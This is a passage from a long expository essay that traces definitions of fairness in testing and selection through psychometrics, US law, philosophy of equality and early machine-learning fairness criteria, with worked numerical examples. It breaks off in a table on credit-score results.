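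Let p be an applicant's chance of success, and let U stand for the utility of a true positive (TP), false positive (FP), false negative (FN) or true negative (TN). With no limit on places, the institution should admit the applicant when

p × U(TP) + (1 − p) × U(FP) > p × U(FN) + (1 − p) × U(TN).

Suppose an employer chooses the utilities below. Because group 2 has long had fewer opportunities, the employer counts a successful hire from group 2 as worth more and the rejection of a capable member of group 2 as a loss.

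| Outcome | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and succeeds | 10 | 15 |
| Hired and fails | −10 | −10 |
| Rejected, would have succeeded | 0 | −5 |
| Rejected, would have failed | 0 | 0 |

Thirty people apply from each group, each with a 40% chance of success, so the employer expects 12 from each group to succeed. Hiring the group 1 applicants yields a utility of 12 × 10 − 18 × 10 = −60, and rejecting them yields 0, so the employer rejects them. Hiring the group 2 applicants yields 12 × 15 − 18 × 10 = 0, and rejecting them yields 12 × (−5) = −60, so the employer hires them. With these utilities, an applicant needs a 50% chance of success to be hired from group 1 and a 33% chance to be hired from group 2.

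With a fixed number of places, the employer adjusts both cutoffs until the last person hired from each group adds the same expected utility. Raju, Steinhaus and colleagues show in *A Logistic Regression Model for Personnel Selection* that if the utilities are the same for both groups, the last person hired from each must have the same chance of success, which is Einhorn and Bass's rule. Anyone who wants a different result has to say whose success or failure should count for more.

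Novick and Petersen saw this openness as the procedure's purpose. They thought the parity formulas obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. The procedure also includes all four outcomes in the calculation, so it has no neglected converse to contradict it.

Choosing the numbers is difficult. If the employer in the example changes group 2's 15 and −5 to 12 and −2, the required chance of success rises to about 42%, and all thirty applicants lose their jobs. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, calls the approach clearly desirable but hard to carry out, because people may never agree on the utilities. The psychologist Arthur Jensen held that only selection on individual predicted performance maximises utility. Camilli replies that this assumes one kind of benefit outranks all others. To illustrate the disagreement, Camilli cites a 2003 Supreme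 Court case about the University of Michigan's law school, in which the majority considered a diverse class a substantial educational benefit and Justice Clarence Thomas considered it a marginal one.

### Hunter and Schmidt's ethical positions

John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, also writing in 1976, traced the rival measures to incompatible ethical positions. Under what they called unqualified individualism, an institution should select the people with the highest predicted performance and use any information that improves the prediction, including race. Qualified individualism also selects on predicted performance but forbids using race or sex, even when they would make the prediction more accurate. Under the quota position, each group has a claim to a share of the places.

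Cleary's rule with a separate regression line for each group fits unqualified individualism, while a single line for everybody fits qualified individualism. Thorndike's constant ratio is close to a quota because it sets each group's share of places by its share of qualified people. Cole's measure is harder to classify because it moves places between groups, as a quota does, but Cole defended it as a right of each capable applicant. Jensen nevertheless classed everything except unqualified individualism as a quota method, a label that can hide much of the dispute.

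Hunter and Schmidt conceded that they could not agree on a definition of fairness. Another formula is unlikely to reconcile two psychologists who have the same training and the same data but disagree about ethics. Linn drew a similar lesson that year, writing that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly. Cole had made the same point in 1972, but had still hoped that one model would prove attractive enough to prevail.

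### Bias in a single question

Test makers also had to decide which questions to keep, and they could make progress on this without settling what a college owes its applicants. Camilli recounts that in 1910 Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, was already discarding questions that depended too much on a child's home training.

The obvious check is to compare the share of each group that answers a question correctly. But *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* points out that this comparison assumes the groups have the same spread of ability, which is unlikely. From the late 1970s researchers compared people of equal ability instead. A question shows differential item functioning, or DIF, if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Write I = 1 for a correct answer and θ for ability. A question free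 of DIF satisfies

P(I = 1 | θ, A = a) = P(I = 1 | θ, A = b) for every θ and all groups a and b,

or, more briefly, I ⊥ A | θ. The formula has the same form as separation, with ability in place of the target.

One question on an arithmetic test asks for 30 divided by 120. Another asks for the batting average of a baseball player with 30 hits in 120 at-bats, which is the same calculation for anyone who knows what a batting average is. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take the test, and group 2 includes more baseball fans. The tester sorts everyone by total score into a low band and a high band.

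| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in low band, high band | 20, 80 | 60, 40 |
| Plain division: correct in low band | 40% | 40% |
| Plain division: correct in high band | 80% | 80% |
| Plain division: correct overall | 72% | 56% |
| Baseball question: correct in low band | 30% | 50% |
| Baseball question: correct in high band | 70% | 80% |
| Baseball question: correct overall | 62% | 62% |

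Group 1 does much better overall on the plain division question, but only because it has more high scorers. People in the same band do equally well, so the question shows no DIF. On the baseball question, the groups do equally well overall, but group 2 does better within each band. The most widely used method, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, combines the results from all the bands into one odds ratio. For the baseball question, the ratio is about 0.51, which means that a member of group 1 has roughly half the odds of answering correctly as a member of group 2 with a similar total score.

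Another family of methods fits a curve to each group's answers. In one common version,

P(I = 1 | θ) = exp(αθ − δ) / (1 + exp(αθ − δ)),

where δ is the difficulty of the question and α is how sharply it distinguishes more able people from less able ones. If either number differs between groups, the question shows DIF. With α = 1 and θ = 1, raising δ from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 73% to 50%.

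DIF alone doesn't make a question unfair. In 1984 Shepard, Camilli and Williams found that the gap between Black and white students was larger on mathematics word problems than on computation. If the test is meant to cover the use of mathematics in real situations, reading may be part of what it should measure. Camilli therefore calls DIF unfair only when its cause is irrelevant to what the test should measure. Applying this definition requires finding the cause, which researchers often can't do. A 1951 study of more than 650 intelligence-test questions left many large differences between social classes unexplained, and later researchers found little correlation between the questions that expert judges suspected and those identified statistically.

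A deeper difficulty is that nobody observes θ, so testers usually estimate it from the total score on the same test. Suppose every question in a mathematics test uses English that group 2 finds hard, so that members of group 2 who would otherwise score 15 score 12. The procedure then matches them with members of group 1 who score 12 and know less mathematics. The matched groups may do equally well on every question, in which case the analysis flags none. DIF analysis finds questions that are out of line with the rest of the test, so it can miss a bias that affects every question.

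### Equal measurement, unequal errors

Suppose, though, that a test has no such bias and measures ability equally well in every group. One might expect it to make mistakes equally often in each. In 2008 Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, proved that it generally will not if the groups differ in ability. They define measurement invariance as

P(R | θ, A = a) = P(R | θ) for every group a,

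so that people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Selection invariance requires equal true positive rates, true negative rates, and positive and negative predictive values.

Their small example shows how a test can treat equally able people the same and still wrongly reject a larger share of one group. Everyone in the example is able enough for the job. In the lower group, 80% of people are one unit above the required ability and 20% are two units above. In the higher group, the shares are reversed. The test wrongly rejects 16% of people at the first level and 2% at the second, regardless of group. It therefore rejects 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 13%, of the lower group, but only about 5% of the higher one. The rates differ because most errors happen to people near the cutoff, and more of the lower group's capable members are there.

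Borsboom and colleagues also simulated two groups whose average ability differed by one standard deviation. True positive rates differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. With less reliable tests, positive predictive values differed by as much as 20 points. More precise tests shrink these gaps, and the most efficient improvement is to add questions that measure well near the cutoff, where the errors occur.

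The result also bears on Cleary's measure. Roger Millsap had shown earlier that, except in some unusual cases, a test cannot both measure ability equally well in two groups of different ability and satisfy Cleary's definition. One way to make such a test satisfy the definition is to add questions biased against the lower-scoring group, which is an undesirable property in a fairness measure. The overprediction of Black students' college grades might therefore arise partly because a test measures everyone equally well. Borsboom and colleagues add that this explanation assumes a real difference in the measured ability, which may not exist, and that other causes may contribute.

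They prefer measurement invariance, partly because of a distinction the statistician Howard Wainer put to them. A doctor diagnosing a patient should use everything known about that patient, including group membership. A selection test is a contest, so two people with the same score should get the same result. But they admit that this choice has a drawback. If more of the people selected from a minority go on to fail, others may use those failures to justify prejudice.

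### What the government did

Regulators needed a rule before researchers had agreed on one. In 1971, the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* that a hiring practice could be unlawful because of its effects, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In 1978, federal guidelines gave agencies a rough threshold for selection rates, the four-fifths rule. A practice that fails it has "adverse impact", and the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. The rule is a loose form of independence, which test researchers had mostly rejected as a definition of fairness. The rule is easier to defend as a trigger for an inquiry, and Camilli notes that courts have not applied it rigidly.

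The Golden Rule Insurance Company sued the Educational Testing Service and the state of Illinois over a licensing examination for insurance agents, which it said discriminated against Black candidates. In a 1984 settlement, the testing service agreed to prefer questions that at least 40% of each group answered correctly and on which the success rates of Black and white candidates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. This rule compared raw success rates without matching candidates by ability, so it would favour the arithmetic question above about baseball, which has no overall gap, over the plain division, which has a gap of 16 points. Supporters could argue that when two questions cover the same topic equally well, nothing is lost by using the one with the smaller gap. The president of the testing service later called the settlement a mistake.

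The sharpest conflict was over the General Aptitude Test Battery, which public employment offices used to refer job seekers to employers. According to Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile magazine account, the US Employment Service gave state offices a new scoring system in 1981. The system, which critics called race-norming, ranked each applicant only against others in the same group (Black, Hispanic or other). In one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a percentile of 70, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group. Reason describes a Virginia applicant who was falsely told in a handout that a score of 50 meant beating 49% of test takers nationwide.

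In 1986 Wm. Bradford Reynolds, the Justice Department's head of civil rights, challenged the practice as racial discrimination, while the Labor Department defended it. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* traces the dispute to two interpretations of equality. Opponents held that the law protects individuals and must ignore race. Supporters answered that discrimination had harmed Black Americans as a group, and that using race to include a group differs from using it to exclude one.

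A National Academies committee reviewed the scoring in 1989. Its evidence included a study of 136 working carpenters whose supervisors had rated them.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed the test | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Passers who were good workers | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

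The bottom row suggests that the test overestimates how well Black carpenters will perform, and the top row suggests that it screens out good ones. The numbers are small, the cutoffs were arbitrary and the supervisors may have been prejudiced, but the pattern is familiar. The committee chose between the two readings on historical grounds. It held that the errors of an imperfect test should not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination, and it recommended that some score adjustment continue, though not in its existing form.

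In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress made it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Thorndike's and Cole's rules usually need separate cutoffs when groups differ, and so does the utility model when its users weight the groups' outcomes differently. American employers could no longer use any of these methods with separate cutoffs, but they could still look for better tests and questions.

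### The verdict of 2001 and the testing *Standards*

In 2001 Cole and Michael Zieky of the Educational Testing Service looked back on the search and called its results disappointing, although Cole herself had proposed equal opportunity as the best of the models. Researchers had found no agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair and no statistic that could identify an unfair question beyond doubt. "There were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness", they wrote, and the profession's views often conflicted with the public's.

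The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, had already moved in the same direction. The 1999 edition was the first with a chapter on fairness, which it described as "subject to different definitions and interpretations in different social and political circumstances". It called for test developers to investigate both DIF and the errors of prediction that concerned Cleary. Millsap's result implies that few tests can pass both checks when groups differ in ability.

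The 2014 edition treats fairness as part of validity, the soundness of the conclusions people draw from a score. A fair test measures the same thing in everyone who takes it, and it gives nobody an advantage or disadvantage for reasons irrelevant to what it measures. This definition covers matters that no selection formula addresses, such as a distracting examination room or extra time for a test taker with a disability. It doesn't require any particular ratio of selection rates or error rates, so an employer could use a test that meets it and still reject half of the good workers in one group and 15% of those in another.

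## How philosophers catalogued kinds of equality

By 1976 leading test researchers had concluded that choosing a formula meant choosing between values. Philosophers had argued about those values for much longer, and from the 1950s to the 1990s several catalogued what people mean by equality. They wrote more about incomes, health and legal rights than about tests, but their catalogues show how many choices someone must make before "treat these people equally" has a definite meaning.

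### Like cases alike

The oldest principle in this literature is to treat like cases alike. It goes back to Aristotle, whose concern, according to *Constitutional Law and Equality*, was "proportional equality". An employer who hires one applicant and rejects another with identical qualifications seems to violate the principle.

In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty. No two people are alike in every respect, and any two are alike in some, so applying the principle requires a standard for which likenesses count. That standard alone determines how each person should be treated. If the law gives an electrician's licence to anyone who passes an examination, two people who pass are each entitled to a licence, and comparing them adds nothing. The principle means only that people entitled to the same treatment are entitled to the same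 treatment. According to Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, Westen wanted to banish equality from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm, because it reduces to simpler statements about rights and causes confusion.

Both of the employer's rules in the opening example can be said to treat like cases alike, Rule I among equally qualified applicants and Rule II among the people hired. In *Inequality*, Temkin (2001) points out that even a rule that makes all blue-eyed people kings and all brown-eyed people paupers treats like cases alike, provided that it applies to everybody. Temkin calls this equality as universality, and distinguishes it from impartiality between people and from the view that it is bad when people fare worse than others without having deserved or chosen it. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, accepts universality and impartiality but does not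 consider large gaps between people bad in themselves.

Westen's argument is strong against anyone who hopes to derive a fairness measure from the principle alone. It is a weaker reason to stop talking about equality, because some complaints do seem to depend on a comparison. Suppose a teacher gives one pupil an extra day for an essay, though no rule entitles anyone to it, and a second pupil in the same position asks for the same. If the second pupil has any claim, it comes from how the teacher treated the first. Christopher Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology, but identifies a comparative version that is not, in which one person's treatment is itself a reason for treating another person the same way. It may not be a good reason, since the first extension may have been a mistake.

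### Contested concepts and rival conceptions

If the standard has to come from outside the principle, people will disagree about the standard. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, asked why people keep arguing about words such as "art" and "democracy" even after discovering that they use the words differently. He answered that the proper use of some concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses", and that the disputes are genuine even though no argument can end them.

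To show how this could happen, Gallie invented a championship in a game like skittles. It has no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, though every throw needs some of both. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to convert everyone else. The word "champions" meets Gallie's conditions. It is used to praise an achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently. What counts as playing well can also change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word and has some appreciation of their criteria.

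Gallie considered the objection that the fast team and the straight team are playing different games, so one word covers two concepts. He replied that they compete for the same title if both developed their styles by imitating an exemplar, such as an admired early team, whose way of playing everyone accepts. Fairness in selection easily meets the other conditions, but its exemplar is harder to identify. Cleary and Thorndike would both have condemned a college that rejected capable applicants for being Black, but agreeing on a clear case of unfairness does not give them a shared model of a fair procedure. Pennanen (2021) argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that later readers interpreted Gallie's thesis in diverging ways because it was obscure.

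John Rawls described such disagreements more simply in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as rival conceptions of a shared concept. People may agree, for example, that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people, but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. On this view, "treat like cases alike" is part of the concept of fairness, and a fairness measure expresses all or part of one conception. A formula can state a conception exactly without helping anyone decide whether to accept it.

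### What should be equal?

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, sorted theories by what they equalise and tested each on the case of a disabled person. For example, suppose a government must divide 100 units of income between two people. One person's utility (happiness or satisfied desire) equals the square root of their income. The other has a disability and gets half as much utility from the same income.

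Utilitarians maximise the sum of utilities, which requires equal marginal utility, meaning that one more unit of income adds the same utility for each person. This gives the disabled person 20 units of income and the other person 80. Sen calls the disabled person "doubly worse off", with less income and less benefit from each unit of it. His claim is limited to cases like this one, where the disability lowers marginal as well as total utility. If an extra unit did more for the disabled person, utilitarians would favour that person.

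Equalising total utility reverses the division, to 80 and 20. The natural way to extend this idea to unequal outcomes is to always give priority to the worst-off. Sen objects that this ignores the size of gains and losses. Under this rule, utilities of 3 and 2 are better than utilities of 10 and 1, just as they are better than 4 and 1.

Rawls's theory uses primary goods, things that every rational person is presumed to want, such as rights, opportunities and income. His difference principle gives priority to those who have the least of them. As Clayton and Williams explain, the principle can allow inequality when the prospect of greater wealth leads productive people to create more for the poorest. But when there are a fixed 100 units to divide, it gives each person 50 and ignores the disability.

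Sen then supposes that the disabled person is cheerful by temperament and no less happy than anyone else. Adding a constant 3.54 to this person's utility makes the two equally happy with 50 units each, so equality of total utility no longer supports any extra help. But the person still cannot move about. Sen concludes that utility and primary goods both leave out what he calls basic capabilities, meaning the ability to do basic things such as moving about, getting enough food and taking part in the life of the community. If a wheelchair costs 20 units and would let the person move about, one could pay for it first and split the remaining 80.

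| What is equalised | Disabled person / other person | The same, if the disabled person is cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal utility | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
| Total utility | 80 / 20 | 50 / 50 |
| Primary goods (income only) | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Basic capability to move about | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

Mobility is an easy case because one purchase restores it. Sen admits that weighing capabilities against each other is a serious problem and that the weights will depend on culture. He offers basic capability equality only as a partial guide.

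It can also be hard to tell from a policy which kind of equality a government wants. Dworkin (1981) points out in *What is Equality?* that officials who want equal welfare but know nothing about citizens' tastes may sensibly aim for equal incomes. The two goals call for different policies once officials know enough about, say, disabilities to justify a special tax allowance.

### Who is compared with whom?

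Someone who has chosen what to equalise must still decide whom to compare. In *Equalities* (1981), Douglas Rae and colleagues set out a "grammar of equality" that sorts claims by who is compared, in what respect and how. One of its main distinctions is between equality among persons and equality among groups. Suppose two people in group 1 have incomes of 40 each, while two in group 2 have 20 and 40. The group averages are 40 and 30. If the richer member of group 2 receives another 20, the averages become equal at 40, but the gap between the richest and the poorest person doubles from 20 to 40.

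The selection measures of Cleary, Thorndike and Cole all compare groups, whereas Temkin thinks individuals are what ultimately matters. On his view, an egalitarian should favour transfers from better-off white people to worse-off Black people, but usually oppose transfers from worse-off white people to better-off Black people. He accepts that a society may have to focus on groups for practical and political reasons when it responds to discrimination. A group measure could therefore still be a useful test for discrimination while showing little about how equal individuals are.

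Rae and colleagues also distinguish treating people equally from serving them equally. Two patients who receive the same dose of a medicine are treated equally, but if one weighs twice as much as the other, the dose may serve them unequally. A similar distinction applies to opportunity. People may have the same means of success, such as the same examination and the same time to finish it, but different prospects of passing because their talents differ.

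### When is one inequality worse than another?

Perfect equality is rarely available, so people need to compare unequal outcomes. Temkin considers three situations with the same two levels of welfare. A few people are worse off in the first, half in the second, and most in the third. For example, each situation could have ten people at levels of 10 or 20, none of whom deserves to be worse off. The inequality gives each worse-off person what Temkin calls a complaint, whether or not the person actually complains.

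How large the complaint is depends on whom the person is compared with. Write x_i for person i's level. Measured against the best-off person, the complaint is

x_max − x_i.

Measured against everyone who is better off, it is the sum of the gaps,

Σ (x_j − x_i), over every person j with x_j > x_i.

| | One worse off, nine better off | Five and five | Nine worse off, one better off |
|---|---|---|---|
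| Each complaint, against the best-off | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total of these complaints | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Each complaint, against all those better off | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Total of these complaints | 90 | 250 | 90 |

Inequality gets worse from left to right if we measure it by the total of people's complaints against the best-off. It gets worse and then better if we measure it by the total of their complaints against everyone better off than they are. It gets better throughout if we count only the largest single complaint against everyone better off. Each ordering has a reason behind it. The first fits a common picture of medieval Europe, where a few nobles lived in luxury and nearly everyone else struggled to survive. The third reflects the thought that it is especially unfair for one person to bear the whole burden, as when a bully picks a single victim.

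The choice affects how one judges a reform. Suppose a programme lifts four of the nine worse-off people to the higher level and harms nobody. The total complaint against the best-off falls from 90 to 50, but the total against all those better off rises from 90 to 250. Temkin finds at least twelve such aspects of inequality and thinks that, taking them all together, the half-and-half situation is almost certainly worse in terms of inequality than one in which only a few are better off. He does not think this is a reason to oppose the programme, because equality is one ideal among several and the programme makes four people better off. But its supporters may have to stop defending it as a way to increase equality.

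Economists have turned these ideas into measures. Cowell (2006), in *Gini, Deprivation and Complaints*, connects complaints with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Dividing the totals in the bottom row by the square of the population gives the absolute version of the coefficient, here 0.9, 2.5 and 0.9. For complaints against the best-off person, Cowell and Ebert (2004), in *Complaints and inequality*, started from six axioms. One requires that doubling all incomes doubles the measure, and another that adding the same amount to every income leaves it unchanged. They proved that any measure satisfying all six must have the form

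T = [Σ w_k (x_max − x_k)^e]^(1/e),

where the sum covers everyone except the richest person, the weights w_k are positive and add up to 1, and e sets how much large gaps count. With e = 1 the measure is a weighted average of the complaints, and as e grows without limit it approaches the complaint of the poorest person alone.

The axioms leave the weights and e open, and Cowell and Ebert suggest using them to express ethical values. The choice matters even for three people with incomes of 10, 20 and 30. With equal weights and e = 1, moving 5 units from the middle person to the poorest doesn't change the measure if complaints are against the best-off person, because one complaint grows by as much as the other shrinks. If complaints are against everyone better off, the total falls from 40 to 30. The axioms also fit awkwardly with Temkin's view that a gap of 1,000 matters more when the poorer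 person has 1,000 than when that person has 1,000,000. Cowell and Ebert reconcile the two by separating how much inequality there is from how much it reduces social welfare.

### Three kinds of equal opportunity

Many people who tolerate unequal outcomes want everyone to have an equal opportunity. Philosophers distinguish at least three versions of equal opportunity, which differ most over people whose disadvantage began long before anyone made a decision about them. Suppose a medical school admits everyone who scores 70 or more on a relevant examination, and an applicant scores 52. Suppose also, though nobody could know this, that she lost 12 points because of a bad school and another 8 because of lower natural aptitude.

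Formal equality of opportunity requires that anyone may apply and that the school judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. She has no complaint under this version, because the school read her score correctly. Critics think this standard is too weak. The philosopher Bernard Williams called an equal legal right to become a millionaire "quite obviously not enough" in *Freer than others*, his review of Sen in the London Review of Books.

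Rawls's fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, have the same prospects whatever class they were born into. By this standard she has a complaint about the 12 points, mainly against the society that gave her a bad school. With a good school she would have scored 64, so she would still not become a doctor even in a society that fully satisfied Rawls's principle.

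Luck egalitarians, among them Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen in 1989, object to any disadvantage that people did not choose or bring on themselves. The applicant chose neither her school nor her aptitude, so her complaint covers all 20 points she lost, and she would have scored 72 without that loss. If she had lost some points by deciding not to study, luck egalitarians would not consider that part of the loss unfair. They need not conclude that the medical school should admit her, since patients need competent doctors and society could compensate her in some other way. All three versions differ from Cole's statistical equal opportunity, which compares only applicants who could already succeed.

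Temkin cares about equality of both opportunity and outcome. Two societies might have the same small share of people living well, but in one a hereditary aristocracy holds all the good positions, while in the other everyone has an equal chance at birth of getting one. The second seems better, but most of its people are still badly off through no choice of their own, and Temkin counts that as a further unfairness.

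### Anderson's objection

Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that luck egalitarians had misunderstood the purpose of equality. Their principle seems to leave an uninsured driver who causes a crash without any claim to medical care. It also seems to require officials to insult people by telling them they will receive money because they are untalented. Anderson held that egalitarians should instead try to end oppression and create a society where people relate as equals. For the rejected applicant, the important question would be whether people without a prestigious career have to defer to those who have one, and whether they lose their standing as citizens.

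Relational egalitarians can object to relations that an equal distribution would leave in place, such as a husband's authority over a wife who has as much money as he does. Choice's *Review Of "Social Equality"* (2015) includes patriarchy, slavery, officer and soldier, and teacher and student among its examples of unequal relations. Few people want to abolish the last two, so relational egalitarians need a way to tell acceptable hierarchies from objectionable ones.

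A luck egalitarian can reply to the case of the driver with Temkin's pluralism. A harsh result shows that equality is not the only thing that matters, and compassion is reason enough to treat the driver. The reply works less well against the charge of insult, since extra money from a compassionate official may be just as humiliating. Luck egalitarians can also point to unfairness without any bad relationship. If two villages respect each other and neither has power over the other, but one has poor soil and its children go hungry, the difference still seems unfair. The two approaches are compatible in any case. T. M. Scanlon describes his own position as both relational and pluralistic, according to Wolff's review of *Why Does Inequality Matter?*

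### Complaints that need no comparison

Joel Feinberg, in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974), distinguished comparative from non-comparative justice. Comparative justice concerns what people should get in relation to others, as in sharing out a limited good or awarding a prize. Non-comparative justice concerns what each person should get because of their own rights or deserts, so a person can have a complaint without knowing how anyone else fared. Feinberg's clearest examples of non-comparative injustice were unfair punishments, unfair grades and derogatory judgments. A court that convicts an innocent defendant wrongs that person however it treats other defendants, and convicting every other innocent defendant too would make matters worse.

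A procedure can therefore treat like cases alike and still wrong everybody. In the National Academies' study of carpenters, 50% of the good Black workers failed the test, compared with 15% of the good white workers. This gap supports a comparative complaint, that one group was treated worse than the other. An employer could remove that complaint by also failing half of the good white carpenters. But if a good carpenter deserves to pass, about 25 more white carpenters would then have a non-comparative complaint, that they didn't get what they deserved.

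## Machine learning defines fairness again, 2008 to 2017

By 2001 leading test researchers had given up looking for a single formula for fairness. Within a decade computer scientists were writing their own formulas, because they worried that programs trained on past decisions would repeat the discrimination in those decisions. They mostly worked without the testing literature and reinvented several measures from the 1970s. They also added two ideas that test researchers had not formalised: a distance that measures how similar two individuals are, and a comparison of each person with the same person had they belonged to another group.

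### Discrimination-aware data mining

A bank that trains a program on its old lending decisions may teach it to copy a prejudiced loan officer. In 2008 Dino Pedreshi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed searching such records for discriminatory rules, a method they called discrimination-aware data mining. Suppose the bank refused 20% of all applicants from one district but 50% of the Black applicants from that district. Adding race to a rule based on district then multiplies the refusal rate by 2.5. Pedreshi and his colleagues used this ratio as their measure of discrimination, and an analyst flags every rule whose ratio exceeds a chosen limit.

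Deleting race from the records doesn't solve the problem, because other columns can reveal it. In a segregated city, for example, a person's address is a good predictor of race. From 2009, Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and others therefore tried to make a program's decisions statistically independent of a person's group, a criterion called independence or demographic parity.

Two of Kamiran and Calders's methods change the training data before the program learns from it, as Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) explain in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. The 200 applicants in the opening example include 50 qualified people in group 1 and 20 in group 2. "Massaging" changes some of the labels. If the employer relabels 15 unqualified members of group 2 as qualified and 15 qualified members of group 1 as unqualified, each group has 35 people labelled qualified. Reweighting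 keeps the labels but makes some records count for more and others for less. Each qualified member of group 2 might count as 35/20 = 1.75 people and each qualified member of group 1 as 35/50 = 0.7, with matching adjustments for the unqualified.

If a prejudiced supervisor assigned the labels, either method may undo some of the damage, but if the labels are correct, massaging trains the program on 30 false ones. The employer can't tell from the data alone which is the case.

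### Individual fairness and its metric

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples of procedures that satisfy demographic parity and still treat individuals badly. In the first, a firm deliberately picks unqualified people from a minority, so that their failure seems to justify rejecting the minority later. In the second, an advertiser shows a product to equal shares of two groups, but chooses people who want it from one group and people who don't from the other. In the third, a firm chooses the wrong people by accident. If the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and those in another go into finance, a firm that recruits only economists gets the best of one group and the weakest of the other.

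Dwork and colleagues started instead from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Write M(x) for the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, meaning how much they differ in ways that matter for the task, and let D be a distance between two sets of probabilities. The procedure is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

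Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes-or-no decision, and with the simplest choice of D, it lets two people's chances of selection differ by at most d(x, y). If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of getting the job, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

An ordinary cutoff usually breaks the condition, because two applicants one point apart can have chances of 0 and 1. The procedure has to use some randomness, so that chances rise gradually. If each point on a test adds 0.1 to the distance, the chance of selection takes at least ten points to rise from 0 to 1. Within this limit, the employer may choose the procedure that best serves its purposes, and can find it efficiently by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

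Most of the moral judgment lies in choosing the metric d. If d is 0 for every pair, the employer must give everybody the same chance, and if d is 1 for every pair, it may do as it likes. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether an applicant with a score of 60 from a bad school resembles one with 60 from a good school or one with 70. Dwork and colleagues note that some college admissions offices already add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students, which amounts to adjusting the metric. Westen's complaint about treating like cases alike, that the result depends entirely on the standard of likeness, applies here as well. But the condition at least requires people to write the standard down, where others can dispute it.

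Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They admitted that justifying access to such a metric was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that even with a trustworthy judge of similarity, nobody can guarantee the condition for all pairs after learning the distances for only a sample of them. The paper offers a weaker guarantee instead.

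The condition also limits how far selection rates can differ between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and we can pair each member of one with a member of the other so that partners are 0.1 apart on average. The selection rates then differ by at most 10 percentage points. The smallest average distance that any such pairing can achieve is called the earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues proved that it equals the largest gap the condition allows, provided no two people are more than 1 apart.

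The condition offers little protection when groups differ greatly. In an example adapted from Dwork and colleagues, a lender has 100 minority and 900 majority customers. Ninety people in each group have poor credit, and the rest have good credit. A lender who wants to avoid the minority could show an insulting advertisement to everyone with poor credit. This would drive away 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority while treating people with similar credit identically. Demographic parity would prevent this, but the lender would then have to ignore credit almost entirely. As a compromise, they suggested requiring parity between groups and keeping the strict condition only within each group.

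### Repairing a score after training

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, avoided the need for a metric by using the outcome Y. They objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They proposed instead equalized odds (separation) or the weaker equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Cole had proposed the weaker measure under the same name in 1972, but the 2016 paper cites no test researchers.

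They also showed how to repair a finished program without retraining it. Rule II from the opening example has a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups, but its false positive rate is 0.2 in group 1 and 0.05 in group 2. To equalise the false positive rates, the employer can leave group 1 alone and use a lottery for group 2. Each group 2 applicant whom Rule II would hire gets the job with probability 0.96, and each one it would reject gets the job with probability 0.16. On average this hires 16 × 0.96 + 4 × 0.16 = 16 qualified people and 4 × 0.96 + 76 × 0.16 = 16 unqualified ones. Group 2's true and false positive rates are then 0.8 and 0.2, the same as group 1's.

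The lottery doesn't help group 1, and it gives the employer 12 more unqualified workers. An employer can add mistakes at random but can't remove them that way, so equalized odds limits accuracy for every group to what the employer can achieve for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues counted this as an advantage because the employer bears the consequences of its poor predictions and so has a reason to collect better information. Cole had argued similarly that the institution should bear the burden. The incentive only works if better information exists at a price the employer will pay.

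Hardt and colleagues tried the measures on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, belonging to Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
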